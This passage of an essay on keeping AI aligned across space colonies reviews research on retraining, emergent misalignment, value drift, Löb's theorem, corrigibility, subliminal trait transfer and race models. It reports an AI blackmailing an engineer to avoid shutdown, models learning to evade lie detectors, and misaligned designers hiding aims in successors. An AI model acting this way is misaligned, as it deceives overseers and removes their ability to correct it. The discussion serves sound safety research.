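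This works far better than Qi and colleagues' repair and has almost no downside. Founders could prepare for it by sending the AI's original training examples with the ship, along with instructions to mix them into any later training. The examples would have to be packed separately because the data needed to run an AI doesn't include them.

Anthropic uses a related method on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the company's written principles and on stories about admirable AIs. In a fictional office scenario where the AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. But that training also aimed at harmlessness, so the study did not test what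 happens when later training works against it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships by the rules of a charter, even if another ship is cheaper. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable choice also followed the charter. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the main model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

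Here 2% was enough, while OpenAI's team needed 75%, probably because the remaining examples taught different things. In OpenAI's experiment they showed good code, which directly opposed the bad lesson. The other 98% of the shipping examples fitted either motive, so nothing in the fine-tuning supported the charter. A colony's working records would often be just as ambiguous. On most days the safe way to run a water plant is also the cheap way, so a few weeks in which the managers cut corners could decide what the AI learns from decades of data.

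### Changing the AI's aims on purpose

Baines and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, with documents about dispatchers who seek profit. It worked equally well, so the method doesn't depend on whether the values are good. The model chose profit 92% of the time, and 2% of charter examples cut that to 46%.

If a colony's elected council successfully retrains the AI to obey the council instead of the founders, alignment has not failed by the definition used here, provided the council is now the AI's rightful overseer. The founders may dispute that, but the disagreement is political. The same technically holds for a dictator who makes the AI help enslave half the colony, although few people would call the dictator a rightful overseer. That is misuse of the AI, which is not a rogue agent because it remains under somebody's control.

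Better alignment methods make such changes easier. Tice and colleagues say that people with bad values could use any technique for shaping a model's values. The first step can be ordinary. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for example, uses documents much like Anthropic's to give a model particular values concerning animals. Many readers will approve of those values, but a colony of ranchers could use the same technique to instil the opposite.

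West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, go further and argue that successful alignment itself helps an opponent. The more clearly a model distinguishes good conduct from bad, the easier it may be to find that distinction inside the model and reverse it. Minder and colleagues found some evidence for and against this. When they interfered with the part of their models that produces refusals, the better-aligned models lost the most resistance to harmful requests. But the models with values from the start of pretraining still made the most aligned choices in moral dilemmas. Refusals seem easier to remove than values, at least by this method.

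The founders might most like an AI that settlers can teach new things but whose values they can't change. Better alignment alone therefore can't produce one. The founders would need an AI that refuses some changes, which is a different property from being aligned and brings its own dangers.

A deliberate change can also go wrong. A council might train an AI to obey it and get one that obeys only in situations like the training examples. Because that failure would be accidental, it counts towards the per-build failure rate.

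### Retraining over and over

Most of these experiments involve only one or two rounds of retraining, whereas a colony might retrain its AI thousands of times. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the idea that an aligned AI will generally end up misaligned after enough changes, even if its developers check it each time with the same imperfect tests. Random changes push the AI in all directions, and developers correct only the misalignment they can see, so the rest builds up. Correction can also make the tests less reliable, because training a model until a lie detector stops firing partly teaches it to avoid setting off the detector.

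They also give the main objection, which is that it isn't obvious why random change should lead to hidden misalignment. That is a very particular state too, since the AI has to look right on every test. Random change would be more likely to lead there if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, but nobody has shown this. In their simulation of 10,000 AIs, the ones that drifted quickly and visibly were soon caught and replaced, so drift slowed over time. How far it got before slowing depended heavily on how many stable AIs there were at the start. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the idea is probably false for current models and remains an open question for stronger ones.

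A colony has a defence that they don't discuss, similar to the resets available to a colony that runs an exact copy. It can make each new fork from the founders' original file instead of from the previous fork, so that no AI is ever more than one round of changes away from the system the founders tested. But the colony then has to teach each fork all the local knowledge again, so after a few thousand years a single round involves large changes. The defence also works only if the settlers still want the original's aims.

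### How far this carries over to superintelligence

These experiments count bad answers, mostly to short questions, and don't measure the chance that retraining produces a rogue agent. In the most dramatic cases, the researchers chose bad training data on purpose. Betley and colleagues describe the misalignment as diffuse and without a goal, meaning that a model that talks at random about enslaving people isn't pursuing a plan to do it. They also warn that their tests may not predict practical harm.

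Much of the detail is also specific to current methods. Emergent misalignment seems to depend on personas that models learn from human writing, and an AI that learned differently might not have them. Retraining would be safer if engineers could keep an AI's aims separate from its skills.

However, Betley and colleagues found the effect stronger in more capable or larger models, as did *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Qureshi reports the same view in a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Owain Evans, one of the *Nature* paper's authors. This trend need not continue up to superintelligence. If a model reacts to the intent behind its examples, a more capable model will be affected more by examples that really are malicious, but it should also be less likely to mistake a change in the air-supply rules for malice.

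Some of the alignment problem would remain with any AI that its owner can rewrite. Tests of the original don't prove anything about the altered version, so the colony would have to test again after every change. A method that reliably gives an AI the aims its owner wants would work for any owner. People can repair an AI only while it lets them. In the experiments, researchers could always retrain a model that went wrong because it couldn't stop them. A superintelligent modified copy might be able to stop settlers from retraining it, so they would have to find the fault before giving it real power.

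A careful colony has a much easier task than the founders did. It starts from a working system, it can ask the fork and the original the same questions and compare the answers, and it can add the founders' safety examples to its own. But nobody outside the colony can make it take these precautions, and the settlers who most want to drop the founders' rules are also the least likely to use the founders' examples.

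## AI systems that build their own successors

Retraining can improve an old design only up to a point. Settlers who want a far more capable AI will probably ask their current one to design a successor. That successor may have nothing in common with the AI in the founders' file, even though that AI designed it.

A successor is a new system, so somebody has to align it, and that attempt could fail. The designer would be an aligned AI far more capable than the people who aligned the first one, which is a much better starting position than humanity's. But each successor will design the next, and each designer has to judge a system more capable than itself. Over many generations, small errors in the AIs' aims might fade, add up or grow.

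### The case for proof

Small chances of corrupting an AI's aims add up over a long chain of redesigns, just as they do over many colonies. Testing can't easily show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, so some researchers turned to mathematical proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that follow the same standards it does, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

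Take a simple agent, A, that acts only after proving, in a fixed system of logic T, that the act is safe. A considers building B, which follows the same rule in the same logic but thinks a thousand times faster. Switching B on is itself an act, so A has to prove that it is safe. A can't do this by working out everything B will ever do, because an AI that could foresee all of B's decisions would have no use for B. It needs a general argument:

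1. B acts only after proving in T that the act is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A can establish the first step by inspecting B's design. The second step is where the argument breaks down.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about systems of logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system, T, can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself.

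The proof uses a trick of Gödel's to build a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, since checking a proof is a mechanical task, and from these two facts T proves P. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Now assume that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", which amounts to L. So T proves L and therefore, by the first step, proves P.

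For the second step of the argument, A needs T to prove that any act of B's that T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every act B might take is safe, including opening an airlock in a crowded dome. A sound logic can't prove that, so if A's logic is sound, A can't approve B, even though B reasons exactly as A does. A also can't prove in this way that its own future decisions will be safe.

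There are ways around the problem, but they have drawbacks. A could use a stronger logic, T plus the assumption that T's proofs are true, which would let it approve a B that uses T. But B's own successor would then have to use a still weaker logic, and eventually the chain would end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described subtler constructions in which the chain never ends, but did not regard them as a full solution.

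A colony could also keep A as a checker. B would find the proofs and A would verify them, which is far easier than finding them. Löb's theorem is no obstacle because A ends up with an actual proof for each action. However, B could never act faster than A could check its proofs, and it couldn't run the colony's next starship unless A was also on board.

If an AI demands certainty that its successor will be aligned, Löb's theorem blocks the most direct way to get it. The theorem doesn't show that aligned successors are impossible. Today's AI systems act on trained judgement without proving anything first, so the theorem doesn't stop them from building successors, but they have no guarantee that those successors will be aligned.

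### From proof to probability

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described the more general task of trusting an agent whose actions you can't predict. Someone playing chess against a strong program can be fairly sure that it will win, but can't predict its moves. If they could, they would play as well as it does. An AI needs the same kind of confidence in its successor. Fallenstein and Soares worked mostly with proof-based agents because nobody yet had a good theory of how to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

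Scott Garrabrant and colleagues supplied such a theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their method assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. No bettor with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits from its mistakes while risking a limited stake. One consequence is a form of self-trust. Roughly, given that its later probability for a claim will be above 90%, the method already assigns the claim about 90%. This is weaker than guaranteeing that every proof is correct, so it doesn't run into Löb's theorem.

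The guarantee applies only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the method is far too slow to use. It also covers only beliefs, so a successor might have accurate beliefs about what the settlers want without caring about it.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't stop agents that reason with probabilities from preserving their standards. Armstrong hadn't shown that such agents do preserve them, but the paper sketches results to that effect for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome, including several that follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their circumstances.

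All of this work assumes that someone has already specified the right aim mathematically. An agent that tiles perfectly would pass on a bad aim as faithfully as a good one. Nobody knows how to read an aim out of a large neural network precisely enough to prove anything about it.

### Christiano's ravine

Paul Christiano thought this view was too pessimistic. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that builders don't have to align an AI perfectly if they can make it roughly corrigible, meaning that it helps its overseers notice and fix mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

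An agent ordinarily prefers successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of what its overseers want, it will pass the distortion on, and the next generation may add another. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseers' preferences, even where its own differ. It may have only a rough idea of what the overseers want, but it can tell that they would like that idea to become more accurate, so it will build a successor that is better aligned than itself. Christiano calls this a basin of attraction, because a line of AIs that starts close enough to what the overseers want will move closer with each generation. Small errors would then be corrected, whereas on the usual view they could lead the line further off course.

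A colony's inherited AI might slightly misjudge how much risk the settlers will accept in farming. When they ask it to build a successor, it tells them that it has often been unsure about this, suggests ways to check, and makes the successor easier to correct on that point. The mistake shrinks even though nobody had identified it beforehand.

Christiano's argument requires the AI to accept correction because its overseers want it to. An AI that accepted correction only because it happened to share their long-term aims and found cooperation useful could become their opponent if its aims turned out to differ slightly from theirs. Christiano thinks the required motive is fairly easy to learn, since an AI doesn't need a detailed picture of human values to predict that people will object to being deceived.

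Yudkowsky's main objection is that an AI might look corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it reconsiders the principle of corrigibility with greater intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it looks up and reconsiders. He may be right, but he is predicting how future AIs will work, and he granted that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of learning.

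Critics have also asked what would bring a straying AI back. They compare it with a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Controllers can correct nearly any mistake while the receiver works, but they lose control if a bad upload disables it, and the probe does nothing to prevent this. A corrigible AI is supposed to differ by protecting its controllers' ability to correct it. Critics and proponents disagree about whether it would still do so after a redesign, and nobody can measure corrigibility well enough to check. A designer that selects successors using imperfect tests may choose ones that only appear corrigible.

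A related objection is that corrigibility is itself an aim, so learning can disturb it like any other. For example, an AI that is no longer sure who counts as a settler doesn't know whose corrections to accept.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi splits an AI's objective into five parts and ranks them so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable or telling the truth. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model in which a person may want to shut the agent down. Other researchers have designed goals that extend corrigibility to any new agent a corrigible agent creates, but they have tested the basic version only in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

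Corrigibility also needs competent overseers. In a colony, the overseers are the settlers, and after twenty generations of AI successors they may understand very little of what they are asked to approve. The AI can explain its plans, but the settlers have to rely on it for the explanation.

### Both ideas in one equation

A simple model makes it easier to compare the two approaches. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let error(n) be the distance between what generation n aims at and what its overseers intend, where 0 is perfect alignment and 1 is the point at which they lose control. Each generation passes on some multiple, a, of the error it inherited and adds a fresh error, b:

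error(n+1) = a × error(n) + b

The proof-based approach is meant to make b, the error each redesign adds, exactly zero. If the first AI also has no error, the error then stays at zero whatever the value of a, the factor that multiplies inherited error. Christiano accepts that b will be above zero and relies on a being below 1, so that each generation removes part of the error it inherited. If the first AI has no error and b is 0.01, the results depend almost entirely on a.

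| Value of a | Error after 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When a is 0.5, the error settles at 0.02 however long the chain becomes. When a is 1, errors simply add up, and the overseers lose control at the hundredth generation. When a is 1.1, they lose control at the twenty-sixth. The larger numbers in that row show only that control was lost long before.

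Suppose each successor inherits a times its predecessor's error, and each redesign adds a new error b. If a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a). Being barely below 1 isn't enough, because with a at 0.99 and b at 0.01 the error creeps towards 1, the level at which control is lost. If a is above 1, more careful work only delays the loss of control. With a at 1.1, making b a hundred times smaller postpones it from generation 26 to generation 73. A colony would therefore do better to put its effort into getting successors that correct inherited errors than into making each redesign slightly more exact, at least until it is sure that a is below 1.

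The model leaves out sudden failures. Christiano allows that some changes could push an AI out of the basin altogether, after which nothing pulls it back. If each redesign had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing this (the per-build failure rate), a chain of a thousand redesigns would have almost a 10% chance of failing, even with *a* = 0.5. A small *a* does not reduce the per-build failure rate.

The number of generations also matters, and it may be small. If computers approach physical limits, further redesigns will gain little. With a = 1, twenty generations would bring the error to only 0.2. If superintelligence comes before interstellar travel, the founders would also have gone through much of the chain before any ship left.

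### AI's part in AI research today

AI systems have begun helping to build their successors, though people are still in charge. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks examining how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

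The estimate is rough. Lorica reports it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz nonetheless stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

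Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

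These findings concern speed and provide little evidence about whether AI passes on good aims. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI can practise and check for itself, but nobody has a reliable way to score whether a new system has the right aims. If AI speeds up work on such tasks much more than it speeds up alignment work, each successor will have had less alignment work done on it, and b in the model will rise from one generation to the next.

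AI can also help with alignment research. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had AI agents look for a hidden aim that researchers had trained into a model, by questioning the model and examining its internal activity. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many investigations succeeded in 42%. Current agents are presumably much better. But the researchers could check the agents' answers because they had planted the aim, and an AI checking a real successor would have no known answer to compare with.

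### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers now often train a new model, the student, partly on text produced by an older one, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the surprising finding that a student can inherit a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

In the procedure that *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes, researchers instruct a model to have a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that visibly refers to the trait. Then they fine-tune an unaltered copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences and ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is. The student names cats more often than it did before, though the fine-tuning data contained only numbers. The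 effect also works through computer code and written reasoning, and Cloud and colleagues passed on misalignment in the same way.

Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same network. Training the teacher to favor cats slightly changes its parameters, which slightly changes all its outputs, including the numbers it chooses. Training the student to imitate those numbers pulls the student's parameters in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that, for a small enough training step from a shared starting point, imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher.

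Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B it appeared with only some animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share a starting point, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

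Newer results weaken some of these limits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model while training the whole network. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting points, training data and architectures. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and among those the chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting point and order of training data, 19% passed and the typical rise was under one point.

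This is mostly encouraging for a colony. Settlers who suspect a flaw in their old AI could train its successor from a different starting point and avoid most of this kind of inheritance. They couldn't rely on removing whatever looked bad from the training data. After a few centuries, an AI will have written most of the colony's records, so settlers would struggle to find training text it hadn't influenced.

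Tests of the teacher are also a poor guide to what it will pass on. When Tang and colleagues took the documents that gave the teacher its preference and rewrote them in the first person instead of the third, the teacher's preference grew stronger, but its students picked up less of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own trait. An AI designer might therefore pass every test and still give its successor a trait the testers hadn't looked for.

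### What happens after ten generations

Testing whether errors grow as models train their successors takes more than one generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it produce number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. Each student then produced the numbers used to train the next fresh copy. When the first teacher was asked to choose an animal, owls appeared in every answer. Across three such chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth. Owls appeared in none of 300 answers from the original model.

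From the first generation of students to the tenth, each kept on average about 90% of its predecessor's rate, so a was about 0.9. But the loss slowed over the generations, so an owl preference could last much longer than a constant a would suggest. Vo and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would eventually disappear or level off.

The trait was also easy to miss. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that had come with every training example, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls completely. But their internal activity still shifted in the first teacher's direction on every test question. Adding that shift to the untouched model made it mention owls, even without the instructions. A colony that tested a successor in slightly the wrong setting could wrongly conclude that an old flaw had disappeared.

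There are only three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of them because the teachers in those chains produced plenty of usable numbers. A preference for owls is also harmless, and nobody was trying to remove it.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested how seven traits, including misalignment and contempt for people, changed when they trained each model on ordinary text from its predecessor. When every generation started again from the original model, traits usually faded or held steady, for as long as 20 generations in some tests. In the experiments with documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also fragile. In one case, adding two examples to the 24 that had first taught the trait turned growth into decay.

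The result changed when each generation continued from the previous model instead. The team trained every model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, much as a company might keep updating a product whose users like its latest style. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. This growth corresponds to a value of a above 1, although it can't continue forever. The strongest cases also tended to ruin the model's writing, and in another of the experiments a model trained to be superstitiously optimistic came to answer almost entirely in emojis. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard, since a model in that state is of little use. The safeguard would be weaker if a more capable AI could hold an extreme aim and remain coherent.

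So the way a colony makes its successors can determine whether a is above or below 1. Going back to a sound original each time seems much safer than building on the latest version, as it was for forks. But a successor is worth building largely because it improves on the original. The students in these experiments were no more capable than their teachers, so the experiments don't test the hardest part of the problem, which is whether a designer can judge something more capable than itself.

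None of these models chose what to pass on, either, but a superintelligence would. An aligned designer could look for its own flaws and keep them out of its successor. A secretly misaligned designer would have reason to build a successor that shares its aims, and could hide those aims in data that look harmless. The settlers' best protection would be to have an AI from a different lineage check the work, if they have one.

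### A misaligned AI has the same problem

A rogue agent that wanted to spread or improve itself would also have to make successors that share its aims. Löb's theorem applies to it too, as does the difficulty of judging a more capable mind. It could try to make its successors corrigible to itself, but once they reached other stars it would be too far away to correct them.

It might therefore prefer to send out exact copies, protected by the same error correction that a careful colony would use, and put off improving itself until it understood alignment better. This would slow it down and might leave it weaker than rivals that took the risk. An AI with crude aims would have less reason to wait. If it only wanted as much matter as possible turned into computers, most of its successors would probably do that well enough even if they differed from it in other ways. Its successors might also drift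 and come into conflict with it, but this would help the settlers little, because an AI that drifts away from one bad aim is unlikely to end up sharing the settlers' aims.

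## Colonies that build a new AI from the start

Settlers who distrust their ship's AI, and anything it might design, can train their own. This puts them closest to Earth's position before the first superintelligence, because they have no aligned system to start from. But they can still use the founders' library, so they may know that somebody has aligned a superintelligence, and perhaps how. The danger of training a new AI therefore depends on how much of the danger on Earth comes from building a superintelligence for the first time.

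### Why settlers might refuse an inherited AI

Nobody has studied why a space colony would refuse an AI, but the most obvious reason is distrust. Checking an AI's file can't rule out a hidden flaw that every copy shares, and building an unrelated AI is a sensible protection against one. But the distrust may extend to the alignment textbooks, most of which AI probably wrote if Earth already had superintelligence when the ship left. A settler who thinks the AI is lying is unlikely to trust its advice on aligning another one.

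Politics could also lead a colony to build a new AI. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. A country that relied on American models could see that its supply depended on the US government. The founders of a colony can't take back a model that is already on the ship, but that model may still enforce rules that no settler voted for.

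A religious community might leave home because it believes no machine should have authority over people, and wipe its copy of the AI on arrival. If its descendants change their minds two hundred years later, they will have no AI, no specialists and perhaps no books on the subject. A colony could also lose its records in a war, or keep its copy of the AI but lose the industry needed to build a computer that can run it.

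Other settlers might start from scratch because they have found a better kind of AI. Many current alignment methods are specific to language models and might be useless for a machine that learns in some other way. They could have all of Earth's alignment research and still lack the knowledge they need, possibly without realising it.

### The first-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare's review, they are worried about future systems smarter than humanity as a whole, rather than any AI that exists now, and they want work towards those future systems to stop.

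An important part of their case is that humanity's first critical attempt has to succeed, a point Yudkowsky restated in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Engineers normally learn from failures, and they can experiment as often as they like on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. But they need to know how an AI behaves once it can, and if the first test of that goes badly, nobody is left to learn from it. Yudkowsky compares relying on tests of weak AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

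One of his examples is NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but none of this reproduced eleven months in zero gravity.

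The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses the argument in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). If you never want a certain failure to happen, you have to avoid it on every try, including the first. Opening a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough, as with the Moon landing. Carlsmith's main worry is that weak AI may not be similar enough to strong AI for this to work. Yudkowsky describes the dispute in nearly the same way. He says he never claimed that experiments teach nothing, only that they won't teach enough.

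A colony with good records is in a much better position. The records would describe how a superintelligence behaved when it could have killed everyone, and Earth's first builders can't safely get that evidence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that the lethal problem is the lack of a "Textbook From The Future" containing the simple methods that really work. His example is that for decades, most neural networks used a complicated mathematical function where a very simple one works much better, and he expects the first superintelligence to be full of similar mistakes. He didn't say alignment was impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries. By his reasoning, a later attempt by people who have the textbook should be much less dangerous.

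How much a colony's attempt counts as a new first try depends on what it builds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the less an attempt resembles all the earlier ones combined, the more it counts as a first try, so a civilisation can face several first tries in a row. Many space probes had flown before Mars Observer, for example, but nobody had flown that particular probe. Settlers who build AI the way the founders did, on similar computers, are making something close to a second attempt, but if they build a new kind of AI, they face another first try.

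Old lessons can also mislead. Yudkowsky's example is France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts that he thinks would easily have held in the First World War. The French command expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion by at least three days, but in 1940 Germany crossed it too fast for the French to respond. Readers disputed some of the military history. One also pointed out that Germany had only one chance too and won, so a single attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely.

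### What the published estimates measure

None of the best-known estimates of AI catastrophe gives the chance that a single attempt to build an AI will fail. The most cited figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. One question asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents to the same survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task.

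AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another survey, from 2024, whose results are still to come. The 2023 figures were still the standard comparison in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported 241 AI models' answers to the same question. Almost all the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The answers presumably reflect what people have written about the subject, so they add little independent evidence.

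Some specialists give higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% but gives no date. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

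Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate is more useful here because it separates the parts of the risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, people can build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced abilities, at a price they can afford: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
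3. Building a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

These multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The first two steps don't matter for a colony that has already decided to build, and the remaining four multiply to about 10%. Inherited knowledge mainly affects the third step. If it cut that step's 40% to 4%, the total would fall to about 1%. The 4% is an invented figure, used to illustrate how strongly the result depends on whether safe designs stay harder to build than dangerous ones.

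Even the 10% figure covers more than the risk from building one AI. Carlsmith estimated the combined effect of every such system on Earth up to 2070, and the survey question covers all future AI advances, including ones that people misuse. A colony might also lose control of one AI without every settler dying.

Another problem is that these percentages express uncertainty about how hard alignment is, and Earth's experience will remove some of that uncertainty. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 10% chance that alignment is very hard, so that 99 builds in 100 fail, and a 90% chance that it is easy, so that one in a million fails. This forecaster would put the chance that the first build fails at about 10%. If that build succeeds, the hard case becomes much less likely, and the estimated chance that a similar second build fails drops to about 0.1%.

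Another forecaster might also say 10%, but because any project has a one-in-ten chance of a fatal mistake. This forecaster would still say 10% after Earth's success. The surveys can't tell these two people apart, though their views imply very different futures for the thousandth colony. (Both would also need to be sure that Earth's AI really was aligned, and wasn't just waiting.)

### Which causes of failure would return

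Good records remedy missing knowledge more completely than they remedy the other causes of the alignment problem. Settlers who had lost or rejected the records would lack that knowledge again, and settlers with a new kind of AI would lack some of it.

The problem of poor execution would recur in every colony. An organisation can have the necessary knowledge and fail to use it, as happened at Chernobyl. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had already worked out how that type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. Officials judged the technical fix too expensive, so the manuals instead forbade operators to let the reactor get close to those conditions. But the control room didn't display the key value that would have warned the operators, who had to get it from a computer in another building.

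A colony building a new AI from an alignment manual could misapply it. Its engineers might skip a test that needs equipment they can't make, or follow a step without understanding what it is meant to prevent. A small colony would also have fewer specialists to notice the mistake. To reduce these risks, the founders could send software that runs the tests automatically, and settlers could practise on weaker systems whose correct results they already knew.

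Deliberate misuse would also return, and good alignment methods might make it easier, but it doesn't count towards the per-build failure rate.

That leaves competitive pressure, which can cause failure even when every builder knows how to avoid it.

### A race between settlers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Any team in the model can make its AI completely safe by accepting slower progress. This assumption is optimistic for Earth but reasonable for a colony that already has a proven alignment method. The model therefore suggests how much danger could remain even when teams know how to make AI safe.

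Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

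A larger μ means that ability matters more compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by dropping every precaution. When μ is 6, doing so closes only a sixth of the gap.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

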